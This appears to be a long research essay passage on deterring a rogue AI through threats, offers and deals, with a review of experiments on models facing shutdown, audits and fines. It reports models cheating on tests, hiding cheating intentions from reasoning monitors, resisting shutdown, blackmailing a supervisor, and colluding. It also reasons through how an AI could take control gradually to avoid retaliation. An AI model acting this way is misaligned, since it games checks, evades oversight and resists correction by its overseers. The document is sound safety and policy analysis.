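The last option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Of the options, these tools would do the least damage to human infrastructure, and a government could run the second kind on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. But nobody has built these tools, and one with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might itself escape human control.

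Vermeer concludes that the pulse, the internet shutdown and the specialised tools are all unlikely to be reliable, though the tools look the most promising. An AI could reach the same conclusion about the pulse and the shutdown, and would have little reason to fear measures that might hurt people more than they hurt it. Vermeer also assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, and such an AI has the least to lose from damage to shared infrastructure. If the authorities know which machines the AI is using, Vermeer thinks that cutting power to one cluster of data centres or one region would probably be better than a pulse. That threat is also easier to believe, because fewer people would suffer.

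### Schelling's two answers

Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty, since carrying out a nuclear threat could destroy the country that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threatener can gain by giving up its own freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to believe that it will fight. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to launch its missiles if a first strike killed its leaders. A government could similarly install a switch that automatically cuts the power if an AI seizes the payment network.

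An automatic switch removes doubt about whether the threatener would carry out the threat, but it can go off by mistake. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have an 18% chance of blacking out the country within a decade. False alarms also make complying less attractive, because the AI could suffer a blackout even if it complied. The AI would have a strong reason to disable the switch, and an AI that wanted a blackout could trigger it. A law requiring a blackout would be safer but less binding, since a parliament can repeal a law in an emergency, and the AI would know that.

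Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately black out the country might still risk a blackout, for example by disconnecting the automated controls that keep the grid stable. Suppose each day without them brings a 10% chance of collapse, and the government threatens to leave them off until the AI returns the payment network. Over three days, the chance of collapse would be 27%. If a collapse would destroy 90% of the network's value to the AI, and the AI expects the government to leave the controls off for three days, an attempt is worth about 38 to it, compared with 40 for complying, so the threat deters it. The expected harm to the government from three days of risk is about 16 units, much less than the 60 from a certain blackout, so the threat is easier to believe.

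The danger is that neither side gives way. Schelling saw such crises as competitions in risk-taking, which tend to favour the side better able to bear the outcome. An AI with its own generators could wait indefinitely while the risk to people grew every day.

### Kavka's paradox

In 1978, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a problem with nuclear deterrence. A nation can have an excellent reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention may prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating may achieve nothing except killing innocent people. A rational and decent leader would know this in advance, and it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to do something they knew they would have no reason to do.

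Kavka later illustrated the problem with a puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the afternoon, so by then you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention, however much you want the money.

A government can avoid the paradox by bluffing, but bluffing is harder against an AI that can read officials' messages and predict their behaviour. The innocent victims would also be the government's own citizens, whereas most victims of a Cold War retaliation would have lived in the enemy's country. This would give an AI even more reason to expect the leaders to relent.

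But people sometimes retaliate even when it does them no good. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, explains in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that an agent that values harming those who have wronged it has a reason to retaliate even after deterrence has failed, so others take its threats more seriously. The group also cites evidence that people who take revenge are often not thinking about deterrence, and may choose punishments that make no sense as deterrents. An AI that had learned this from human history might give a higher q than the government's interests alone would suggest. But people usually direct their anger at the offender, and a blackout would mostly hurt others.

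### Targets that never give in

An AI might fully believe that the government would carry out the threat and still ignore it, because it follows a policy of never giving in to threats. Such an AI is a *threat-resistant agent*.

A small game shows why a policy of refusing threats can benefit a target. A threatener can demand 10 units from the target. If the target yields, the threatener gains 10 and the target loses 10. If the target refuses, the threatener spends 5 to carry out the threat, and the target loses 50. If the threatener makes no demand, nobody gains or loses anything. The threat is worthwhile only if the chance that the target will yield is above one third. A target that always yields loses 10 each time someone threatens it, but threatening a target that everyone knows will never yield would only waste 5 units, so that target loses nothing.

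Theories of rational choice differ on what the target should do if a threat comes anyway. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should pick the action with the best effects and treat everything that the action can't influence as fixed. The threatener has already made the threat, so the target should yield and lose 10 instead of 50. Under *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent should choose as though it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in other people's predictions of that output. If the threatener predicts accurately and threatens only those who will yield, an agent that would refuse receives no threats, so the target should refuse.

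The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected that the advice to refuse can ruin someone who is already being blackmailed, when paying would have been cheap. Defenders reply that an agent who would refuse is rarely blackmailed. The theories differ less in practice than they appear to, because an agent that follows causal decision theory and expects threats has good reason to commit in advance to refusing them.

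### Refusal under uncertainty

Both arguments for refusing rely on the threatener knowing what the target will do. Suppose the threatener tries to predict this and threatens only targets it expects to yield. If its predictions are 90% accurate, a target that always refuses is threatened 10% of the time and loses 5 units on average, while a target that always yields loses 9. If they are only 70% accurate, the refuser loses 15 on average and the yielder loses 7. Refusing is better only if the predictions are more than about 83% accurate. Nobody can yet read an AI's policy reliably from its internal workings, so an AI that refused threats might suffer the punishment without having discouraged the threat.

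In the payment-network example, the AI gets 40 if it complies. If it refuses to be influenced, it gets 50 when its refusal persuades the government not to make the threat and 30 when the government goes ahead anyway. Refusing is better than complying only if the chance that the government goes ahead is below 50%. A government might well go ahead, because it would probably be trying to deter thousands of other AIs too and wouldn't abandon its policy for one.

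A threat-resistant AI also has no reason to ignore harm that would happen anyway. If its attack was likely to crash the grid by accident, it would count that as a loss like any other. It would also count a blackout that the government would want for its own defence, regardless of any expected influence on the AI. It disregards only punishments that the government would have no reason to prepare if they couldn't influence the AI. These punishments are also the least credible, so a threat-resistant AI may differ from an ordinary one mainly when a government has bound itself to pure retaliation.

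### When both sides commit first

If a government irrevocably commits to answering an AI's attack with a blackout, and the AI learns of this before making any commitment, the AI does best to comply. If the AI has already committed to ignoring such threats and the government knows it, the government does best not to make one. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, even before finding out what the other has done. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem "commitment races" in 2019. If both sides commit, the AI attacks, the government causes the blackout, and both are worse off than if either had given way.

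Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give a simple case of the same failure in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*. Two agents can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. An agent that would be appalled to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing.

Governments have some advantage in the race to commit first, because they can pass laws before a particular AI exists, and the AI may learn about those laws in training. But an AI might be able to prove its commitment by showing others its code, which no government can do. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains destructive conflict as the result of a gamble, in which each side pushes for better terms without knowing how the other will respond. A spiteful agent is more tempted to gamble, because it minds the destruction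 less if its opponent suffers too.

### AIs that change their own goals

An AI might become resistant to threats even if its original goal had nothing to do with them. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser worries that someone will blackmail it by threatening to destroy paperclips. It rewrites its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would be extremely bad for it, and lets potential blackmailers see the change. It expects to end up with more paperclips this way, so the change serves its original goal.

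Changing its utility function in this way makes sense for an AI only if it cares how other agents will treat it and those agents can see at least part of that function. An AI that was far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make the change. Other agents would also want evidence that was hard to fake, since the AI would do better if it could pretend to change, or change and arrange to switch back later. Showing its utility function also has a drawback for the AI, because a government could then see what else it values.

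Blackmail is also hard to define. Miller and colleagues compare the agent that demands $80 of the $100 with one that reasonably asks for $50, and with a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 latte until the customer pays. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly would refuse ordinary trade, or refuse to bribe an enemy when that was worthwhile. If it defined blackmail too narrowly, it would remain vulnerable to threats phrased as offers.

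### Surrogate goals

The paperclip maximiser could also give itself an intense dislike of green paperclips. Enemies who want to hurt it will then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal of having as many paperclips as possible, of any colour. This dislike is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent really cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to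 work. If the agent refused and Alice carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to object. It only works if Alice believes that the agent really cares about the burned money.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 101 written scenarios. In one, a fraudulent business directory threatens either to spread rumours about a restaurant or to burn its own money. The model was meant to give in to both threats equally often, without becoming more averse to burning money in other situations. Telling the models about the surrogate goal worked much less well than training a model on examples or dividing the task into three separate prompts. These prompts asked a model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the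 translation. Training and the three-prompt method matched the models' usual responses about equally well, and the three-prompt method had the fewest side effects.

A surrogate goal could make threats against shared infrastructure less harmful. If an AI minded losing an idle data centre as much as losing the national grid, a government could threaten the data centre and spare the population. The threat would also be far more credible, because destroying an idle data centre would hurt the government much less than a blackout would. That helps the government but gives the AI a reason not to adopt the goal itself. Bob's agent is no easier to coerce with its surrogate goal than without it, because burning $100 costs Alice as much as the advertisements would. Developers would therefore have to give the AI the goal, and if they could shape its goals that precisely, they would do better to remove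 its wish to seize the payment network.

### Threats and offers

People could offer an AI something it wants instead of threatening it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that are hiding goals of their own but are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In return, such an AI might stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or show its developers how it has been deceiving them.

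In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter objected that such deals would break the rule against negotiating with terrorists. A reply pointed out that refusing to pay ransoms works because kidnappers then have no reason to take hostages. But if an AI already has dangerous goals, people are better off when it offers them a deal than when it doesn't. This suggests that a proposal is a threat rather than an offer if its target would prefer that the other side had never been able to make it.

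Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Telling an AI that it will get electricity only if it behaves is a threat if it normally receives electricity, and an offer if it doesn't. An AI could turn a deal into extortion by demanding payment not to attack. To discourage AIs from inventing a danger to get paid, Redwood Research suggests paying only those that really were scheming and were able to help.

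### The case against threatening AIs

Another participant in the discussion imagined a paperclip maximiser that could make 10 paperclips by cooperating, 100 by successfully rebelling, and X by rebelling and failing. This participant wanted people to commit to making X as low as possible. Others called the idea immoral and extremely dangerous, and one quoted Carlsmith's objections.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith rejects deterrence by punishment on moral and prudential grounds. The moral argument is that AIs may be beings whose interests matter. Creating them and controlling what they want and can do already raises serious questions, and punishing them for not cooperating is worse, especially if they have no fair way to decline. Carlsmith thinks any punishment should be at least as limited, humane and proportionate as we expect for people, and that even this standard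 may be too low.

The prudential argument against threats is that they commit an agent to making things worse for someone else even when this no longer serves any purpose. Carlsmith thinks conflicts between powerful agents making such threats are basically the worst way the future could go. The argument concludes that people should avoid introducing threats first and should treat AIs as they would want more powerful agents to treat them. The participant who quoted Carlsmith added that people who made such threats would be the ones acting like terrorists, and that the AI could reasonably refuse to negotiate.

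That last point is a strong objection to threatening an AI to extract work from it, but a weaker one to threatening retaliation if the AI attacks. Bob has done nothing to Alice when she threatens him, whereas an AI that seizes a payment network has harmed people first. An AI could refuse to give in to extortion and still accept that others may defend themselves. However, a national blackout goes far beyond self-defence if it can't recover the network, and it would punish people and other AIs that had done nothing wrong. Carlsmith's objections are therefore strongest against the threats that are also the hardest to believe.

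### What payment changes

A payment raises the value of complying. If R is the value of the payment to the AI and m is its estimate of the chance that people will pay, the deterrence condition becomes:

C + mR ≥ p × S × (1 − qL)

Suppose an AI values complying at 10 and a successful takeover at 100, and thinks a takeover has a 40% chance of success. Without a threat, the expected payment, mR, must be at least 30 for the AI to comply. If the AI thinks people are 75% likely to pay, they must offer 40, and if it thinks they are 50% likely to, they must offer 60. At 25%, they would have to offer 120, more than the AI would gain from a successful takeover. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly large offer can itself make people less believable, so raising the offer can't fully make up for a lack of trust.

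Payment also works on a threat-resistant AI. A weak threat, with qL at 0.09, would reduce the payment an ordinary AI needed from 30 to 26.4, while a threat-resistant AI would still need the full 30. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* points out another advantage of payment, because an AI that dislikes breaking promises will be more reluctant to attack once it has accepted a deal. In Carlsmith's terms, the deal adds to its inhibition.

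People never have to carry out a threat that works, but they do have to deliver what they promised when an AI accepts an offer. They lose nothing if the AI rejects an offer, but if it defies a threat, they must either cause a blackout or get a reputation for bluffing. Threats are also harder to make credible, because people can build a record of honoring their offers but can hardly black out a country a few times to prove that they would do it.

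Paying an AI to cooperate raises its own version of Kavka's paradox, because once the AI has cooperated, people may see no further reason to pay. The AI can't sue them, since the law doesn't treat it as a person. Redwood Research suggests that developers give the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company. Most of the money would stay in reserve until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the agreement.

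Negotiating is risky for the AI as well, because it may have to reveal goals that its developers could then use against it. To avoid this, one participant in the discussion suggested that developers make a one-sided promise to reward any AI later found to have passed up chances for sabotage. The AI could earn the reward without revealing its goals.

Carlsmith adds that a reward must improve the AI's best peaceful option more than its best hostile one. Even legal protections given to every AI can meet this condition, because they would mean little to an AI that had overthrown the legal system. The reward needed could still be too large if the AI had insatiable goals, especially if other AIs were planning a takeover and competed for its help by offering it a growing share of the proceeds.

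## What present AI systems value and how they react to threats

The effect of a threat or an offer depends on an AI's own estimates of C, S, L and q, and nobody has measured these for a real system. But researchers have asked language models which outcomes they prefer, told them that somebody would check their work or that their employer might pay a fine, and ordered them to shut down in the middle of a task. Most of these experiments had other purposes, but they give some idea of whether today's models have preferences that could make them susceptible to threats.

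### Preferences in hypothetical choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of written outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger models. The largest models chose in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time. These models also valued a gamble at roughly the average utility of its possible results, as the deterrence condition assumes.

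To test for instrumental value, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible results. One starting point might lead to the good result 70% of the time and the other 20%. Larger models came closer to valuing each starting point by the results it was likely to lead to. This is some evidence that models value things as means to an end, but rating a hypothetical situation is very different from acting to protect a power supply.

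The models also chose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 received one month to five years later. The answers of GPT-4o and other large models closely fitted hyperbolic discounting. If the same pattern governed their actions, such models might plan to comply with a threat and then abandon the plan when an opportunity came close. But the analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and it is unclear what a delay in receiving money means to a language model.

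Worryingly, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models were more averse to having their values changed. But they also tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. When an outcome involved a quantity, such as a number of lives saved, utility usually rose with the logarithm of that quantity. If models valued resources in the same way, they would be easier to deter than a risk-neutral AI, but the tests covered things like lives and wellbeing, not resources that a model could use.

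Critics of such findings often object that a model's preferences shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, which deals only with shifts caused by the order of the options. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found much larger shifts when they measured the patience of seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model repeatedly answered a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. The answers give a discount rate k, where a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value.

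The models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, so a reward a year away kept between 31% and 90% of its value. Ozer and Nti then told the models that they were under pressure and asked the same questions again. On average, k rose almost thirteenfold, which would cut the most patient model's 90% to about 42%. When the models were told about the pressure in a fresh conversation, k rose less than threefold. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model takes a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Because k is this unstable, it would be of little use to a government deciding how long a threatened blackout should last.

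### From preferences to behaviour

A model with a stable ranking of outcomes might still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the preference test on seven models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, which supports the earlier finding of coherent preferences.

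They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of work, one from each version, without seeing the promises. Excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

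The models did better work when Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to do well, winning 77% of the comparisons. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only about 40% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So the models responded to instructions and to obvious harm, but their finer preferences did not affect how hard they tried.

This makes it harder to design a threat by asking an AI what it values. But the promised outcomes were things like lives saved in a certain country, never anything the model itself needed, and the models had little reason to believe in the sponsor. Preferences may also have more effect on which option a model picks than on how well it writes. In the 2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of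 the time.

### Threats and audits

Some users believe that threatening a chatbot improves its answers. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, using five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They compared a plain prompt with eight others, including a threat to punch the model, a promise of a trillion dollars, and an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly every time. They ran each question 25 times with each prompt.

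Threats and tips made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, but nobody could predict which questions a prompt would help. The shutdown email made both Gemini models noticeably worse on the engineering questions because the models discussed the email instead of answering.

This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the models were presumably already trying to answer, and a threat can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. To test deterrence, an experiment has to forbid something that the model can do and has some reason to do.

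Ozer and Nti tested models on 20 small programming tasks that no model could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told each agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted only if every test passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the faulty one. In 120 runs each, the two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

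Some runs included a threat of shutdown. Ozer and Nti expected it to make cheating more common, because it pressured the models to succeed rather than penalizing them for cheating. It had no effect on the three models that cheated, which did so in 67% of runs with the threat and 68% without it. Criticism for repeated failures raised the rate to 86%.

Other runs included a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The notice raises the chance of detection, which is part of q, but it mentioned no punishment. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the notice and 75% with it. Kimi K3, which Ozer and Nti added later, went from cheating in 57 of 60 runs to 26. DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. The planned test pooled the original five models and found no reliable effect, so the differences between models are only suggestive.

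A model's explanations were a poor guide to what would deter it. In an earlier part of the study, the models role-played having human impulses and explained why they would refuse to take a shortcut. The auditor notice reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had mostly given moral reasons and never mentioned getting caught. The notice had almost no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, although they had sometimes cited the risk of getting caught.

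Neither the threat nor the auditor worked nearly as well as one sentence telling the agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs that included this sentence. It may have raised C in the deterrence condition by giving an honest agent a way to succeed, but it was also a clear instruction, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

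Other studies find that warnings have limited effects. In *CheatBench* (2026), reminders to behave honestly could greatly reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) told agents that somebody would monitor their actions, their reasoning or both. These warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly, and in one case increased it.

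### Fines of different sizes

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports the closest test of an explicit penalty. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that called for suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company an extra $2,400. Each version of the scenario mentioned either no fine, a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, or a $7,200 fine with a likely audit.

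The small fine was no larger than the saving, so the company could expect to profit from breaking the rule unless it was certain to be caught. When the rule was worded as a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it 100% of the time if the prompt mentioned no fine, 34% with the small fine, and 100% with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed every time with or without the small fine.

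Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late, because they saw the fine as a price. Similarly, a weak penalty seems to have weakened some models' inhibition, in Carlsmith's sense, so that they weighed the penalty against the benefit of a prohibited act instead of ruling the act out.

A weak threat against infrastructure could have the same effect. Suppose complying is worth 10 to an AI and a successful attack is worth 100, but the AI's dislike of breaking rules lowers the value of success to 80. The AI then attacks if its chance of success exceeds 0.125. If a threat with a qL of 0.09 removed that dislike, success would be worth 91 and the threshold would fall to 0.11, making the AI slightly more willing to attack.

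Evidence that a penalty had been enforced increased compliance more. Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed a more neutrally worded rule 8% of the time when the fine was small, but 92% of the time after learning that another company had received a fine. A government can't easily demonstrate a blackout this way.

The experiment has two main weaknesses as evidence about deterrence. The size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit rose together, so their effects can't be separated. The fine also fell on the company rather than the model, which was told to save the company money. The results show that some models can weigh a stated penalty against a stated gain on someone else's behalf.

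Models can also reproduce the effect of punishment on people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B simulated the inhabitants of several countries, and simulated crime fell as the perceived severity of punishment rose. But a model can correctly predict how fear of punishment would affect a thief without fearing punishment itself. To support their view that legal penalties would influence AIs, Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which models adjust their behaviour to changing legal incentives. But the results with small fines suggest that learning of a sanction can make an agent behave worse.

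### Penalties that change how an AI offends

Criminologists have begun to ask why AIs break rules. In *The Rise of Machine Criminology*, Tacconelli proposes a field that would look for the causes in an AI's design, training and interactions instead of asking who is liable. Tacconelli suggests that complex systems may always keep some tendency to break rules. If so, a government would still have to respond to some attacks even if it had a very good deterrent.

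Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, examined 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules. They found nothing like classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because they expect punishment. Developers and victims suffered the consequences of the agents' actions, but the agents did not. This is weak evidence that AIs can't be deterred, since the record consists only of cases where something went wrong.

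Lemieux and Abouzeid see a closer match with *restrictive deterrence*, in which a sanction changes how offenders offend but not whether they do, as when a drug dealer moves from the street to a private flat. They cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anthropic also reported that exposing a model's reasoning to grading during training had made it much less useful for monitoring.

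A penalty in training changes the model instead of threatening it, so the model does not have to expect or fear anything. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that nobody has shown that the AI and human cases share a cause. But the danger they describe also applies to threats, because an AI that knows what triggers retaliation has a reason to avoid the trigger while keeping its goal.

Suppose a government threatens a blackout if an AI openly seizes the payment network, and the AI puts both q and L at 0.9. If complying is worth 10 and success is worth 100, the AI attacks only if its chance of success exceeds 0.53. If it could take control gradually and so put q, the chance of retaliation, at only 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.12. The threat would then have led the AI to act discreetly, and the government would lose the warning that an open attack gives.

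Barriers can redirect an AI too. In one incident, a website's defences stopped an agent from downloading a public dataset, and the agent fetched the same file from a less protected server. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore recommend checking, after every new countermeasure, where the behaviour has moved.

### Resistance to shutdown

Some models act to avoid shutdown, but how often depends heavily on their instructions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models were solving simple maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Several sometimes interfered with the shutdown so they could finish.

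According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

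These results might reflect a goal of staying in operation, or only a goal of finishing the current task. Thorstad cites work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in which clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three models, even when the instructions said that a newer system would replace them. The team also found that models always complied if the order came after they had finished the problems. A model with a strong goal of survival should have resisted in both cases. In the title of their paper, Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to incomplete tasks.

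An experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain this way. In it, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was planning to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, and Futurism reported that nearly all the best-known ones resorted to blackmail. Most models still did so when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would share their priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

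More recent evidence mostly suggests that AI systems act to complete their tasks rather than to survive. Ozer and Nti's agents didn't cheat more to pass tests when threatened with shutdown, as they should have if they had cared about survival and believed the threat. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the UK AI Security Institute investigated an agent that had used fake identities to get malicious code accepted, and concluded that "the agent took these actions to complete the task it had been set". Models can still act out a fear of death, however. When asked to assume human impulses, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 25% of dilemmas with no pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown.

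An AI that resists shutdown to finish a task places instrumental value on running. Some researchers take little comfort in this, because a capable AI could find the same reason to resist in almost any task. But for a government choosing a threat, it matters whether the AI values running as a means or for its own sake.

| What the threat would do | An AI that values running for its own sake | An AI that only wants to finish its task |
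|---|---|---|
| Delete the AI before it finishes | Could deter it | Could deter it |
| Delete the AI after it finishes | Could deter it | No effect |
| Leave the AI running but destroy its finished work | No effect | Could deter it |
| Pause the AI until after the task's deadline | Little effect | Could deter it |

If the main goal of today's models is to complete tasks, a rule that cancels a model's task as soon as it misbehaves would be more likely to deter it than a later blackout. Nobody has properly tested this prediction, because researchers in the shutdown experiments used shutdown as an obstacle and did not offer to call it off if the model behaved.

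### An experiment on reliance

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested threats against infrastructure that a capable AI needs for a long-term goal. In existing experiments, the threat is deletion of the model, a fine for its employer, or nothing worse than an audit. The tasks are also short, so the experiments can't show how an agent would weigh a loss that would set it back by years.

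Researchers could study this safely in a simulated economy, where an agent pursues a project over hundreds of rounds. They would train three versions of the same model:

- The *terminal* version wants a particular simulated data centre to keep running.
- The *instrumental* version wants to design as many medicines as possible and needs the data centre for its calculations.
- The *absent* version also wants to design medicines but has its own computers and no use for the data centre.

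Each agent would get a chance to break the rules and seize resources that would help with its goal. Suppose complying is worth 10 to the agent, success 100 and failure nothing, and it learns that it has a 30% chance of success. An attempt is then worth 30, so without a threat all three agents should try it. The operator then threatens to destroy the data centre after any attempt. If q and L are both 0.9, the threat lowers the value of an attempt to 5.7 for the two agents that rely on the data centre, so they should comply.

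To distinguish those two agents, the researchers could give them a backup data centre. This would lower L to perhaps 0.1 for the instrumental agent, so an attempt would be worth 27.3 and the agent should go ahead with it. The terminal agent cares about the original data centre, so the backup should make no difference to it. The researchers could also tell the agents apart by delaying the destruction until the medicine project had ended.

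| Version of the agent | Threat with no backup | Threat with a backup | Threat to destroy the data centre after the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| Instrumental | Holds back | Acts | Acts |
| Absent | Acts | Acts | Acts |

The experiment should vary q and L separately, which the test of fines did not do, and repeat each condition in several wordings. It should also account for the models' sensitivity to instructions, because an agent can infer from a threat that somebody disapproves of an action, which alone might stop it. To rule this out, the researchers could compare the threat with a risk of accident, for example by telling the agent that seizing the resources has a 90% chance of overloading the data centre and destroying it. An agent that cares about the loss should respond equally to both. One that responds only to the threat is probably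 obeying an implied order, and one that responds only to the accident may be threat-resistant.

Goals that researchers train into a model for an experiment may not resemble the ones that ordinary training produces, so the same tests could be run on unmodified models. Their pattern of choices would show how they rely on the data centre, if at all. A model that acted in every condition might have no use for the data centre, or it might not believe the threat. Letting it watch the operator carry out the threat against another agent would help distinguish these explanations.
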